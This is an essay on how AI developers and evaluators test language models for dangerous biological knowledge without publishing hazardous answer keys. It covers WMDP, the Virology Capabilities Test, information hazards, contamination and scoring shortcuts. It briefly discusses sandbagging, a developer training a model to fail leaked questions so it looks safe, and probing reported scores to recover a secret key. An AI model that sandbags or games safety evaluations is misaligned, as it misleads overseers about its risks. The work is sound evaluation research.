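# Testing language models for dangerous biological knowledge while keeping the answers secret

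## What is being tested, and why the answers are dangerous

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a very large body of it, including a good deal of scientific writing. A model may therefore be able to explain things that would help someone make or use a biological weapon. The companies that build the models, and some governments, now test for this. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several large developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 after testing failed to rule out that the models could help novices develop such weapons.

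In many of these tests, evaluators ask the model questions and grade its responses against an answer key, which is a set of reference answers or a grading rubric. In most subjects, publishing the key is good practice because it lets anyone repeat the test and check the score. Here, the key contains expert answers to questions about biological weapons, so publishing it would give readers the knowledge that evaluators hope the model lacks.

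### From idea to release

Evaluators usually begin with a threat model, an account of the steps an attacker would have to take. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Its threat model for biology begins with "ideation", the planning of an attack, followed by a loop that bioengineers call design, build, test and learn. Design means finding the blueprint of an agent, build covers the procedures, supplies and equipment for making it, and test means measuring its properties. In the learn step, the attacker uses the measurements to revise the design and repeats the loop. The final stage is the release of the agent.

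*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) gives another version, from work by Sandberg and Nelson, which starts a step earlier with a person's malicious or misguided intention. It also marks the point at which data on a computer become a living thing. Testing a model cannot measure its users' intentions, and a program that produces text works mostly on the steps before that point. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews the evidence so far and concludes that AI helps people mainly with digital tasks and much less with physical ones.

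The questions cover the chain unevenly. Li and colleagues looked for topics that would show what kinds of information a model should withhold, but that were unlikely to add much risk if included in a public dataset. They covered ideation partly through the history of weapons and attacks, and wrote further questions on building and laboratory measurement. For release, they relied on the historical questions and added none on releasing agents that could cause a pandemic, because they considered that information too sensitive. A public score is therefore a poor guide to the whole chain, since the choice of questions reflects what evaluators felt able to publish as well as where they thought the danger lay.

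One objection to testing knowledge is that equipment and materials could be the real bottleneck. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may ease that bottleneck, that some kinds of knowledge help a person get around it, and that knowing about a more dangerous agent raises the expected harm even if the other obstacles remain. I think this reply, which is partly a forecast, justifies measuring knowledge but not treating the results as a measure of risk.

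### Knowledge, willingness, capability and uplift

When people say that a model "can help" with something, they may mean at least four different things. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, separates knowledge tests, tests of applied capability, refusal tests and studies of real-world uplift. The differences are easier to see with a harmless subject, such as baking rye bread.

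Baking bread can illustrate the differences between a model's knowledge, its willingness to answer, its ability to use tools, and the uplift it gives people. A model has the knowledge if it can state how long the dough should ferment. Its willingness is whether it gives that answer or declines. Its ability to use tools is whether it can get a loaf baked with a web browser and a connection to a programmable oven. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they already had. To measure it here, researchers would compare loaves made by beginners who have the model with loaves made by beginners who have only cookbooks and the internet.

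A model that refuses every question on a knowledge test scores zero, whatever it knows. A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Willingness to answer has to be scored differently from capability because, as *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) points out, a refusal test in biosecurity has no single correct answer, unlike a technical task. The paper adds that one refusal can make a whole multi-step task fail, so an evaluator trying to measure what a model can do with tools can accidentally measure its willingness instead.

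But software that lets a model plan, call other programs and act on their output can make the whole system more capable than the bare model, as Chan and colleagues note. An exam given only to the bare model won't measure this added capability.

A model can know a lot about biology yet provide little uplift, so uplift cannot be inferred from an exam score alone. In a written test cited by Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Yet in a randomised study of 153 people, described by Chan and colleagues, access to mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, although they made modestly more progress on intermediate steps. The two results do not contradict each other, because the tasks differ.

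Governments probably want to know about uplift most, but it is the hardest of the four to measure. Uplift studies are slow, expensive and ethically constrained. Researchers who run them also risk breaking national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, so they often substitute similar but harmless tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Exams remain attractive because evaluators can give one to every new model.

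According to Li and colleagues, a model that scores low on such an exam probably lacks knowledge that a malicious user would need, but one that scores high is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the right sequence of steps. The conclusion about low scores holds only if the evaluators succeeded at elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do.

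### Why the key is a hazard, and the questions too

In *Hashmarks*, a proposal for testing models without disclosing the answers, Bricman (2023) writes that an ordinary published test on bioterrorism would amount to "a veritable compendium on a topic better left undiscussed". Although much of the content might already be in the literature, the answer key would save a person searching alone from having to work out which facts matter and which sources are wrong, because the experts who wrote it have already done so.

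The general term for this problem comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. False information can do harm as well, but he sets it aside. He distinguishes six ways in which information can carry the risk:

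- A data hazard lies in specific details, such as a blueprint.
- An idea hazard lies in a general idea, which may be all that a well-prepared person needs.
- An attention hazard lies in pointing at something potent, even if it is already "known".
- A template hazard lies in offering an example that others can imitate.
- A signaling hazard lies in what an act of communication reveals about the sender.
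- An evocation hazard lies in a manner of presentation that sets off undesirable states of mind.

The first three matter most for exams. The answers are a data hazard, the questions can be an idea hazard, and the choice of questions is an attention hazard.

A question can reveal information even if its answer stays secret. Suppose a bakery guards its rye bread recipe, and a quiz on the recipe includes the question "How long should the dough rest after the second addition of salt?" A rival who sees only the question learns that the salt goes in twice, that the dough then rests, and that the length of the rest matters enough to ask about. Ten such questions would give the rival an outline of the recipe without the numbers.

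Attention hazards involve facts that are already public. Bostrom argues that they are still dangerous because an adversary must search through an enormous number of possible ways to do harm, and anyone who points to the potent ones shortens that search. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recounts that Japan inferred biological weapons were useful when Western powers publicly renounced them in the Geneva protocols, and developed its own, and that American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a programme. A list of exam questions written by experts directs attention more precisely than either of these did, so some evaluators withhold questions as well as answers. Li and colleagues removed 122 sensitive biology questions from their set before publication, and *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests models working with biological tools, omits one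 of its prompts from the published version for the same reason.

Lewis and colleagues argue that biology has no line between safe and dangerous information, because most of it is useful to good and bad actors alike in varying degrees. They compare a dangerous project to a puzzle in which the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous, because being given it saves the puzzler the most work. This creates a problem for exam writers. The questions that best separate a very capable model from a mediocre one are likely to be those whose answers are hard to find, so the most informative questions will often be the most dangerous to publish. Evaluators can try to avoid this problem by using proxy questions, which ask about nearby or correlated knowledge that is safer to disclose.

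Secrecy also has risks. Lewis and colleagues describe researchers who reported a new toxin in 2013 and withheld its genetic sequence out of caution, so fewer groups could work on a remedy. When other laboratories eventually examined the organism, their results contradicted the original claims. Mistakes in an answer key can likewise go unnoticed for years if few people may read it. Visibly hiding information can also backfire because, as Bostrom notes, an adversary may infer that whatever his enemy hides must be valuable.

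### What needs protection, and from whom

The bread quiz shows how the ordinary way of running a test gives away the answers. Suppose the quiz has ten questions with four options each, and its authors publish the questions and the key in one file. A developer downloads the file, runs its model, marks the answers and announces a score of seven. The public and the developer now both have the recipe, and the developer can also train its next model on it. The authors learn only the score, and they have to trust the developer to report it accurately.

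The authors might instead keep the file and send the questions to the model over the internet. The developer's servers would then hold the questions and the model's answers, but not the answer key. The authors would hold everything except the model itself. This is better for secrecy, but outsiders still cannot check the score and have to take the authors' word for it.

Five things may need protection in such an arrangement. The model's weights (fourth row below) are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

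| What may leak | What it gives away | Whom to keep it from |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | What experts think matters; material to train on | The public, the developer |
| Answer key | The hazardous knowledge itself | The public, the developer, evaluation staff who do not need it |
| The model's outputs | Correct answers, if the model is good | The public, evaluation staff who do not need them |
| Model weights | The developer's product and any hazardous knowledge in it | The public, the evaluator |
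| Item-level scores | Which of the outputs are correct | The public, the developer |

Testers can easily forget that the record of a model's outputs needs as much protection as the answer key. A model that gets nine questions out of ten right has written out nine-tenths of the key, and item-level scores show which of its answers are correct.

Reporting only the total score gives limited protection. Bricman points out that an attacker can change one answer, ask for a new score and see whether it changes. On the bread quiz, the old answer was right if the total falls, and the new one is right if it rises. If the total doesn't change, both are wrong, and trying one of the two remaining options shows which is right. Each question takes at most two extra runs, so an attacker can recover the whole key in at most 21 scored runs, including the first. Anyone who reports totals therefore has to limit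 how often people can request them.

### Preventing harm and preventing contamination

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gives evaluators two reasons to keep a test secret. Published prompts may make misuse easier, and they make it harder to establish that a model did not train on them. Training on test questions or answers, known as contamination, inflates a model's score.

A method can prevent test contamination without protecting public safety, or the reverse. Publishing only harmless proxy questions does little damage to public safety, but the next generation of models may train on them. If an evaluator publishes a hazardous answer key after a model has finished training, the model's score is uncontaminated, but the dangerous information is public. Publishing hashed answers, which replaces each answer with a scrambled code, may hide the key from readers, but a developer can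 still look up the answers to the public questions and train on them. Protecting the public also requires secrecy for longer, because the answers remain dangerous after evaluators retire a test and contamination stops mattering.

Contamination, in which test questions leak into the training data, usually raises a model's score, which is what developers want. In a test for dangerous knowledge, a high score suggests the model is dangerous, so an accidental leak would make it look more dangerous than it is. A developer who wanted to look safe could use the leaked questions to train the model to fail or refuse them while its related knowledge stayed intact. Evaluators therefore have reason to hide the questions from the developer, even when everyone trusts the developer not to spread them.

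### What a good scheme has to do

Bricman's basic aim is to let outsiders verify what they already know about a sensitive subject while preventing them, as far as possible, from learning more. A language model test with this aim has four requirements.

The first requirement is validity, which means the score has to reflect the hazardous knowledge in question. A method that permits only very safe questions, or only answers of a few words, may measure something else. The second is secrecy, which means keeping each item in the table from every party that should not have it.

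Third, someone outside both organisations should be able to verify that a particular model obtained a particular score on a particular set of questions. Private testing meets this requirement poorly. Li and colleagues complain that it holds back research on reducing the risk, and Bengio and colleagues find that evaluators report biological and chemical results in varying detail, or withhold them because they are sensitive.

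The last requirement is low cost. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on 3,668 questions across their three subjects, or roughly $55 a question, and a question that leaks may need replacing. Developers release new models often, so a scheme that requires new questions or a long negotiation each time will probably go unused.

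## Public tests built from safer, related questions

Evaluators can avoid guarding an answer key by writing a test whose answers are safe to publish. Li and colleagues did this with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Anyone can download its 3,668 questions and answers, run a model on them and check a score that someone else has published. But because these are all proxy questions, evaluators have to infer whether a model has the knowledge that worries them most.

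### Precursors, neighbours and components

Li and colleagues divide knowledge into three levels of hazard. General biology, such as what mitochondria do, is harmless, and a model should keep it. Instructions for making a weapon are too dangerous to publish. The middle level is expert knowledge that a weapon-maker would need but that many scientists also use. Li and colleagues drew the WMDP questions from this level, choosing subjects that are precursors to, closely related to, or components of the dangerous knowledge.

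Suppose the owner of the bakery with the secret rye recipe wants to find out, without revealing the recipe, whether a rival could bake the loaf. She could ask how a sourdough starter works, which a baker has to learn before developing any loaf of this kind (a precursor). She could ask how to get a crisp crust, which is one part of the job (a component). Or she could ask about a different rye loaf whose recipe is in every cookbook (a neighbour). The rival could read all these questions and their answers without learning the recipe.

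Li and colleagues give an example from each subject. In biology, research on making existing pathogens more dangerous is a precursor to developing new ones. In chemistry, questions about buying or making materials vary widely in how hazardous they are, so the writers chose questions that were almost too sensitive and treated them as closely related to those that were. In computer security, an attacker needs a payload, a trigger and a way of spreading, and questions about these components can stand in for questions about a finished weapon.

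Questions about precursors and components can show that someone lacks an ability, but not that they have it. If developing a particular rye loaf requires understanding sourdough, a baker who doesn't understand sourdough can't develop it, but one who does might still fail because the recipe takes more than that. Questions about neighbouring topics give weaker evidence, since a person can know one rye loaf and not another. They are useful only because bakers who know one usually know others, and the same is probably true of models that learn from ordinary text. But if a developer deliberately removes the tested topics from a model, this pattern could fail, because the model may still know the untested ones.

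A low score on precursor questions doesn't rule out that a model has memorised a dangerous text. The model could have the text while knowing little of the science behind it, just as a beginner can follow a recipe without understanding why it works. Such a model would struggle to adapt the text or to help when something went wrong.

### Writing and filtering the questions

Academics and technical consultants used threat models to think of questions that an attacker might run into, and wrote four answer options for each. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. The writers mostly chose knowledge that is useful for attack rather than defence, because they also wanted researchers to use the questions to test methods for removing knowledge from a model, and a model that has lost its knowledge of laboratory safety would be less useful to honest scientists.

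The finished set has 1,987 questions on computer security, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. The biology questions, known as WMDP-Bio, cover six topics, some of which are close to ordinary medicine. For example, 228 are about viral vectors, the modified viruses that researchers use in gene therapy to carry genes into cells.

Li and colleagues checked the questions for sensitive content separately from quality. They first asked experts to flag any question that seemed sensitive in the experts' own judgment, and dropped all the flagged questions. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts looked at each question in those subjects. Outside lawyers then helped check the set against US export controls, which cover arms and civilian technology with military uses. Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions as sensitive, about one for every ten they kept.

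This filter is one reason a high score is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues defend publishing their questions on building an agent partly by arguing that a low-skilled person could easily find most of this knowledge through routine online sources. If so, a model that answers these questions well may offer a user little more than a search engine would.

### What follows from a low or a high score

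Li and colleagues' results support their warning that a high score does not show that a model is dangerous. They ran four unmodified models on WMDP-Bio and on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, including law, history and philosophy. The scores are from 2024, and all four models are now obsolete.

| Model | MMLU | WMDP-Bio |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 58.1% | 63.7% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.2% | 74.8% |
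| Yi-34B | 72.6% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4 | 83.4% | 82.2% |

The models rank in the same order on both exams. Four models are too few to prove much, but the result fits the idea that the WMDP-Bio score mostly reflects a model's general knowledge. A developer who trains a more knowledgeable model will therefore probably see its score rise, whether or not it has become more useful to an attacker. Chan and colleagues similarly complain that researchers in this field have often not shown that their tests measure what they are supposed to.

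The other half of their rule, that a low score suggests missing knowledge, is harder to test, because a model can score low for other reasons, such as refusing to answer. Li and colleagues avoided refusals in the open models by comparing the probabilities a model gave to the letters A, B, C and D and counting the most likely letter as its answer. Refusals on these questions seem to be rare anyway. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety evaluation of a programming model, compares it with three other open models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of the biology questions, or about eight, and the other models refused none. Deliberate underperformance is a more serious problem, and evaluators need other methods to detect it.

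A model might also score low because it is bad at multiple-choice exams. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, examined this possibility with models they had trained from scratch on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The filtered models scored lower on WMDP-Bio than a model trained on unfiltered text, but the filter might also have removed exam-like documents that teach a model how to answer such questions. The researchers therefore gave one of the filtered models and the unfiltered model further training on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from other subjects. Both models improved by only about two percentage points, and the filtered one still scored well below the other. Its low score was therefore most likely due to a lack of knowledge, as Li and colleagues' rule predicts.

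However, a model that lacks this knowledge may still answer correctly when given a text to read. O'Brien and colleagues used another model to write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They asked each question both on its own (closed-book) and with the abstract, which contained the answer (open-book). The filtered models did well on the open-book version. A low WMDP-Bio score is therefore evidence of what a model has memorised, but little evidence of what it could do with a search tool.

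O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who has such a search tool could use it directly, so the model would probably add little. This argument is convincing for their own test, because they asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract at hand. It is less convincing for documents that a non-expert couldn't follow without help.

### The check against private questions

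The approach depends on whether scores on the public questions track knowledge that is too dangerous to ask about in public. Li and colleagues checked this with the 122 biology questions they had removed. They tested Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on the public and private questions before and after applying their method for removing hazardous knowledge.

The model's accuracy on the public questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Li and colleagues report that it scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after the treatment, although they give the private figures only in a chart. They conclude that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

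This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because it comes from one model in two conditions. With only 122 questions, chance alone could move a score of 64% by eight or nine points in either direction, so there could be a real difference between the scores described as "similar".

The second comparison is also less informative than it looks, because a model that has lost all ability in a subject will score near 25% on any set of questions about it. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the virology questions in MMLU, which are introductory and harmless, fell from 52.4% to 25.9% after the same treatment. The fall on the private questions could therefore reflect damage to everything the model knew about viruses, rather than a special link between the public and private knowledge.

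A stronger check would run many unmodified models on the public and private questions and see whether the models rank in the same order on both. Even this check would be limited, because the private questions come from the same project and drafting process as the public ones and, though more sensitive, are still exam questions about facts. Chan and colleagues caution that a reduced score is only a proxy and doesn't show that a developer has removed a hazardous capability completely or robustly.

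### Right answers without the knowledge

A multiple-choice question can give its answer away through how the options look. Writers often take care to make the right option accurate, which makes it long, and then fill in the wrong ones quickly. Here is a question about rye bread with this fault:

How does sourdough keep a rye loaf from turning gummy?

- A. It adds sugar.
- B. It dries the flour.
- C. Its acid slows the enzymes that would otherwise break down the starch while the loaf bakes.
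- D. It replaces the salt.

Someone who has never baked can pick C, probably without seeing the question, because it is much longer than the others and is the only one with an explanation. Better options would be "It slows the breakdown of starch", "It speeds the breakdown of starch", "It slows the breakdown of fat" and "It speeds the breakdown of fat". These look alike, so a reader has to know something about bread to choose between them.

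O'Brien and colleagues found that this problem is widespread in WMDP-Bio. Always picking the longest option gives a score of 46%. When they showed three language models the options without the questions, the models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. Llama 3.3 70B scored highest. Its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, about three months before Li and colleagues published the questions, so it is unlikely to have seen the test.

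All three models picked the right option on 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 31.8%, and O'Brien and colleagues class these questions as open to shortcuts. If the models had guessed independently, all three would have been right on only about 20. The figure of 405 may still overstate the problem, because some options are complete statements about biology, and a model that knows the subject could recognise the one true statement among three false ones without needing the question. The model would then be using some knowledge of biology, though not in the way the question's writer intended.

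O'Brien and colleagues made two repaired versions:

- The "robust" subset leaves out the 405 questions and keeps the other 868 in their multiple-choice form.
- The "cloze" subset has 1,076 questions and hides the options from the model. Evaluators put each possible answer after the question in turn, measure how probable the model finds it, correct for length, and count the most probable as the model's choice. This works only if the question makes sense without its options, so they dropped 197 questions of the "all of the above" or "which of these is the most" kind.

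The robust subset removes most of the problem, at least for the three models that O'Brien and colleagues used to build it. Their figures imply that these models would score between 27% and 34% on the remaining 868 questions from the answer options alone, which is much closer to guessing. Another model might find clues that these three missed. The cloze subset addresses the problem more directly, because the model never compares the options, but evaluators need access to the model's probabilities, which developers of closed models often don't provide.

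Removing the questions that can be answered by shortcuts lowers the scores considerably. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the full set, 73.3% on the shortcut questions and 43.2% on the robust ones. The model with the strictest filter scored 39.9%, 49.1% and 34.7% on the same sets. On the cloze subset, the filtered models did no better than chance. Much of the strictly filtered model's score above 25% on the full set probably came from the form of the questions, so a reader who saw only that score would overestimate what the model knew.

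This changes what should count as a low score. A model with no knowledge of the biology could get about 46% on the full set by picking the longest option, so a score of 45% or 50% is compatible with having no such knowledge. Zephyr-7B scored far lower after treatment, at 31.2%, which suggests that it was no longer using clues that require no biology. That fits the suspicion that the treatment disrupted more than hazardous knowledge, although so small a model may never have used the clues much.

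### Scores in 2026

Developers still report WMDP-Bio scores when they release models. The scores below come from the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which only the first document gives.

| Model | Developer | WMDP-Bio |
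|---|---|---|
| Code World Model | Meta | 78.1% (±2.3) |
| Nova 2.0 Lite | Amazon | about 82% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Alibaba | 83.2% (±2.0) |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 86.3% (±1.9) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 86.4% (±1.8) |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 87% |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 91% |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 90.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 90.0% |

The test still distinguishes weaker models from stronger ones, but it no longer separates strong models from one another. With 1,273 questions, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way. Code World Model and Llama 4 Maverick are eight points apart, far more than the margin of error, but Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b are only a tenth of a point apart. The three latest Grok models are also too close to distinguish.

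Other tests in the same documents show differences between models that WMDP-Bio misses. xAI reports that from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6, scores rose from 71.1% to 80.7% on multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory skills and fell from 87.0% to 79.6% on finding the most important mistake in a laboratory protocol, while the WMDP-Bio score changed by less than one point. The WMDP-Bio score had little room to rise, since GPT-4 already scored 82.2% in 2024. The answer key may also be wrong or debatable for some of the questions that models still miss, and more knowledge wouldn't help with those.

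Comparisons with people aren't much help at this level. xAI gives a human baseline of 61% for WMDP-Bio, which Zephyr-7B had already passed in 2024, and notes that such baselines probably underestimate how well experts do in their own specialty. A model that beats the baseline by 30 points may still do worse than the virologists an attacker would want to consult.

The high scores may also overstate what the models know. The questions and answers have been public since March 2024, so newer models may have trained on them, and a total score doesn't show whether they did. Shortcuts inflate the scores too. The reports on Code World Model and Nova 2.0 Lite both list 1,273 biology questions, which is the full set, including the 405 shortcut questions.

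Developers mostly use the scores to compare a new model with existing ones. The report on Code World Model places it level with or below similar open models, and the one on Nova 2.0 Lite places it in the typical range for frontier models. Such comparisons are reasonable evidence that a release adds little to the knowledge of this kind that people can already get, but not that the existing models are safe. In response to its chemical and biological results as a whole, xAI went further and added filters that block requests for restricted knowledge.

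Harder questions could separate the strongest models again, but they would probably have to include the kind that Li and colleagues' experts flagged as sensitive. Evaluators who want a harder test of biological knowledge have therefore tended to withhold the questions or the answers from the public.

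## Restricted tests of expert laboratory knowledge

The harder tests differ from WMDP in their questions as well as in who may read them. Many WMDP questions are about facts that a person could look up. The newer questions mostly describe an experiment that has gone wrong, and the model has to work out why.

### Why evaluators turned to failed experiments

Tacit knowledge is what people learn by doing the work and seldom write down. A rye recipe may tell the baker to mix the dough until it is ready, but only an experienced baker can tell by touch when that is. Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, according to *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, an article by SecureBio, the nonprofit behind several of these tests. Scientists often have to interpret ambiguous results by eye and decide what to do next, and they learn to do this more from lab meetings and hallway conversations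 than from textbooks.

A novice who had every published fact could therefore still get stuck. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on its most capable widely released model, says that practical laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is probably one of the main bottlenecks for a novice trying to create a known biological threat. OpenAI's choice of tests depends on this hypothesis.

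A written test can cover only the part of this knowledge that people can put into words. For example, a baker can write that the dough should feel like wet clay, but a reader still has to learn to recognize that feel.

SecureBio suggests that language models, without laboratory experience, piece together tacit laboratory knowledge from fragments in papers, online forums and patents. If so, much of what seems tacit to any one scientist is already written down, but too scattered for a person to collect.

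### How virologists wrote the VCT

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety introduced the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. They recruited virologists who had at least a year of graduate-level research experience and averaged nearly six. Sixty-eight of them contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

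Other experts then reviewed and edited each question, with writers and reviewers anonymous to each other. SecureBio also dropped the questions that non-experts could answer using web search. This left 322 questions, of which 221 include an image and 101 are text only.

The VCT is private, but it still leaves out a small amount of virology that its authors considered too hazardous, as well as general methods of molecular and cell biology. It covers methods that could be misused and others closely related to them. SecureBio points out that scientists use all of these methods every day for beneficial research. The VCT is therefore a proxy, as WMDP is, though a closer one.

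To get a human baseline, SecureBio gave each expert questions in their stated specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts had not seen the questions before, had 15 to 30 minutes for each one, and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

### Choosing every true statement

Evaluators usually run the VCT as a multiple-response test. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model has to select all the true ones and none of the false ones. Here is a harmless question in the same format:

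A baker makes a loaf from 90% rye flour, and the inside comes out gummy. Which of these could have caused it?

- A. The loaf came out of the oven too soon.
- B. The dough was not acidic enough.
- C. The dough had too much salt.
- D. The baker cut the loaf while it was hot.
- E. The baker kneaded the dough too little.

The right answer is A, B and D. Someone who guesses has to mark each of the five statements true or false, which allows 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 different answers. Only one is correct, so the chance of guessing it is 1 in 32, or about 3%, compared with 25% on an ordinary question with four options and one right answer. For the VCT, the chance ranges from about 6% on a question with four statements to 0.1% on one with ten.

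This format also makes it harder to exploit the shortcuts that O'Brien and colleagues found in WMDP-Bio, such as picking the longest option, because several options may be true and the number of true ones varies. Zhang and colleagues gave VCT questions to people with no biology training, who could search the internet but not use a language model. These people scored 5.1%, which is within the range of guessing and suggests that SecureBio's check against web search worked.

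However, exact-match scoring gives no credit for nearly correct answers. On the bread question, picking A and B scores zero, and so does picking C and E. Zhang and colleagues therefore also calculated an edit distance for their participants, which is the number of statements a person would have to add or remove to reach the correct answer. The edit distance is one for A and B and five for C and E.

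Exact-match scoring also makes small differences in knowledge look large. Suppose a person judges each statement correctly 74% of the time, and that the judgments are independent. This person will answer about 22% of five-statement questions entirely correctly (0.74⁵). Someone who judges 85% of statements correctly will score about 44%, which is twice as high, although they judge only 11 more statements in every hundred correctly. This is only an illustration, because real judgments are not independent and the number of statements per question varies.

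### What the first results showed

In 2025, SecureBio reported that the experts averaged 22.1% on the questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, then the leading model, scored 43.8% on the whole test. SecureBio also compared o3 with each expert on the questions that expert had answered, and o3 did better than 94% of the experts. OpenAI's system card gives the number of experts as 36, so 94% is 34 people.

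Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, in the 81st percentile of experts, and an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%, in the 75th percentile. SecureBio also tested older models and found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, outscored the median expert. Developers had therefore been releasing models above the median expert's level for about a year before anyone had a test that could detect it.

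Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight sets of biology questions, ten times each. The best score on the text-only part of the VCT rose more than fourfold over that period, and o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists. Several models also matched or exceeded experts on a set about cloning DNA and on the biology questions in WMDP and in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

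Justen also found that, surprisingly, writing out their reasoning before answering made little difference to how well models did. But models with a built-in feature for reasoning at length, such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usually scored higher when they used it. An evaluator who leaves this feature off may therefore underestimate a model.

Scores on some older tests, including the biology parts of WMDP and MMLU, stopped rising well below 100%. Justen takes this as a sign that the tests are saturated, meaning they can no longer separate the best models, and that their answer keys contain some errors.

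### Why the number of questions changes

Some reports from 2026 describe the VCT as having 279 questions, because they use a newer version. Reflection (2026), which makes the open model Beam, used the release of 24 July 2026, known as VCT-V2, which has 172 questions with images and 107 without. That is 49 fewer with images and six more without, so SecureBio must have done more than delete questions. One reason for the revision may be that models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key on a few questions, which SecureBio noticed during its first evaluations.

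OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results on 350 virology questions from SecureBio, on which humans averaged 40%. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the VCT as an updated version of that test. A change of format or scoring probably accounts for most of the drop in the human average from 40% to 22%, so a human baseline is useful only when reported with the version of the test it came from.

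The latest revision of the VCT made almost no difference to GPT-6 Astra's score. SecureBio measured 57.8% on the VCT and 57.7% on VCT-V2.

### The other tests

The table below describes the VCT and the tests that developers most often report alongside it. The details come from Reflection, OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues, and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*.

| Test | Format | Questions | Human baseline | Access |
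|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Multiple-response, many with images | 322 (279 in V2) | Mean 22.1%, in own speciality | Private |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Multiple-response | 100 | Median about 31%, in own speciality | Private |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Multiple-response | 200 | Median about 33%, in own speciality | Private |
| World-Class Biology | Written answers marked against a rubric | 96 (70 in 2025) | Mean about 14%, PhD-level biologists | Private |
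| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Short written answers | 108 | Median 42%, 19 PhD scientists | Public source |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | One right option out of four | 60 | 80%, most common expert answer | Private |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short written answers | 156 | 80th percentile 36.4%, 12 PhD scientists | Private |
| BioKnowledge Proxy | 200 with one right option, 100 multiple-response | 300 | None reported | Private |

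SecureBio also wrote the next three tests in the table. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work with human pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use as weapons. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine laboratory methods. Publishing its answers would probably do little harm, so they are presumably kept private mainly to prevent contamination. Meta's report classes the HPCT as a test of high-risk capabilities and the VCT and MBCT as tests of dual-use ones.

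World-Class Biology (WCB) consists of research scenarios that require knowledge only a few specialists have. Models answer in their own words. Reflection used three language models to mark each answer against a rubric that listed the required content and the errors to look for. The majority decided the mark.

Unlike the other tests in this section, ProtocolQA is public. It comes from LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks, and uses published laboratory protocols with gross errors added. OpenAI rewrote the questions so that models have to describe the fix instead of choosing it from a list. Because the original protocols are online, evaluators have to stop models with web access from looking them up, and Wallace and colleagues blocked a website that hosts them. People can also cheat by searching online. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants found LAB-Bench questions posted in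 full.

OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench to avoid this problem. Scientists wrote down protocols that they had used themselves and that were not online. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change several steps substantially. They wrote three questions for each protocol, describing a mistake in carrying it out and the failed result. They submitted more than 100 protocols, and OpenAI kept 52.

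The tacit knowledge set, which OpenAI made with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, goes furthest in avoiding anything a person could look up. Some of its answers are known only to people who have tried the procedure, and others would require asking the researchers who wrote a paper.

For its BioKnowledge Proxy test, Meta worked with outside experts to list the laboratory procedures that an attacker might need for dangerous agents. The experts then adapted each procedure to a "proxy agent", which has similar properties but could do less harm. Meta keeps the test questions private even though they use proxy agents.

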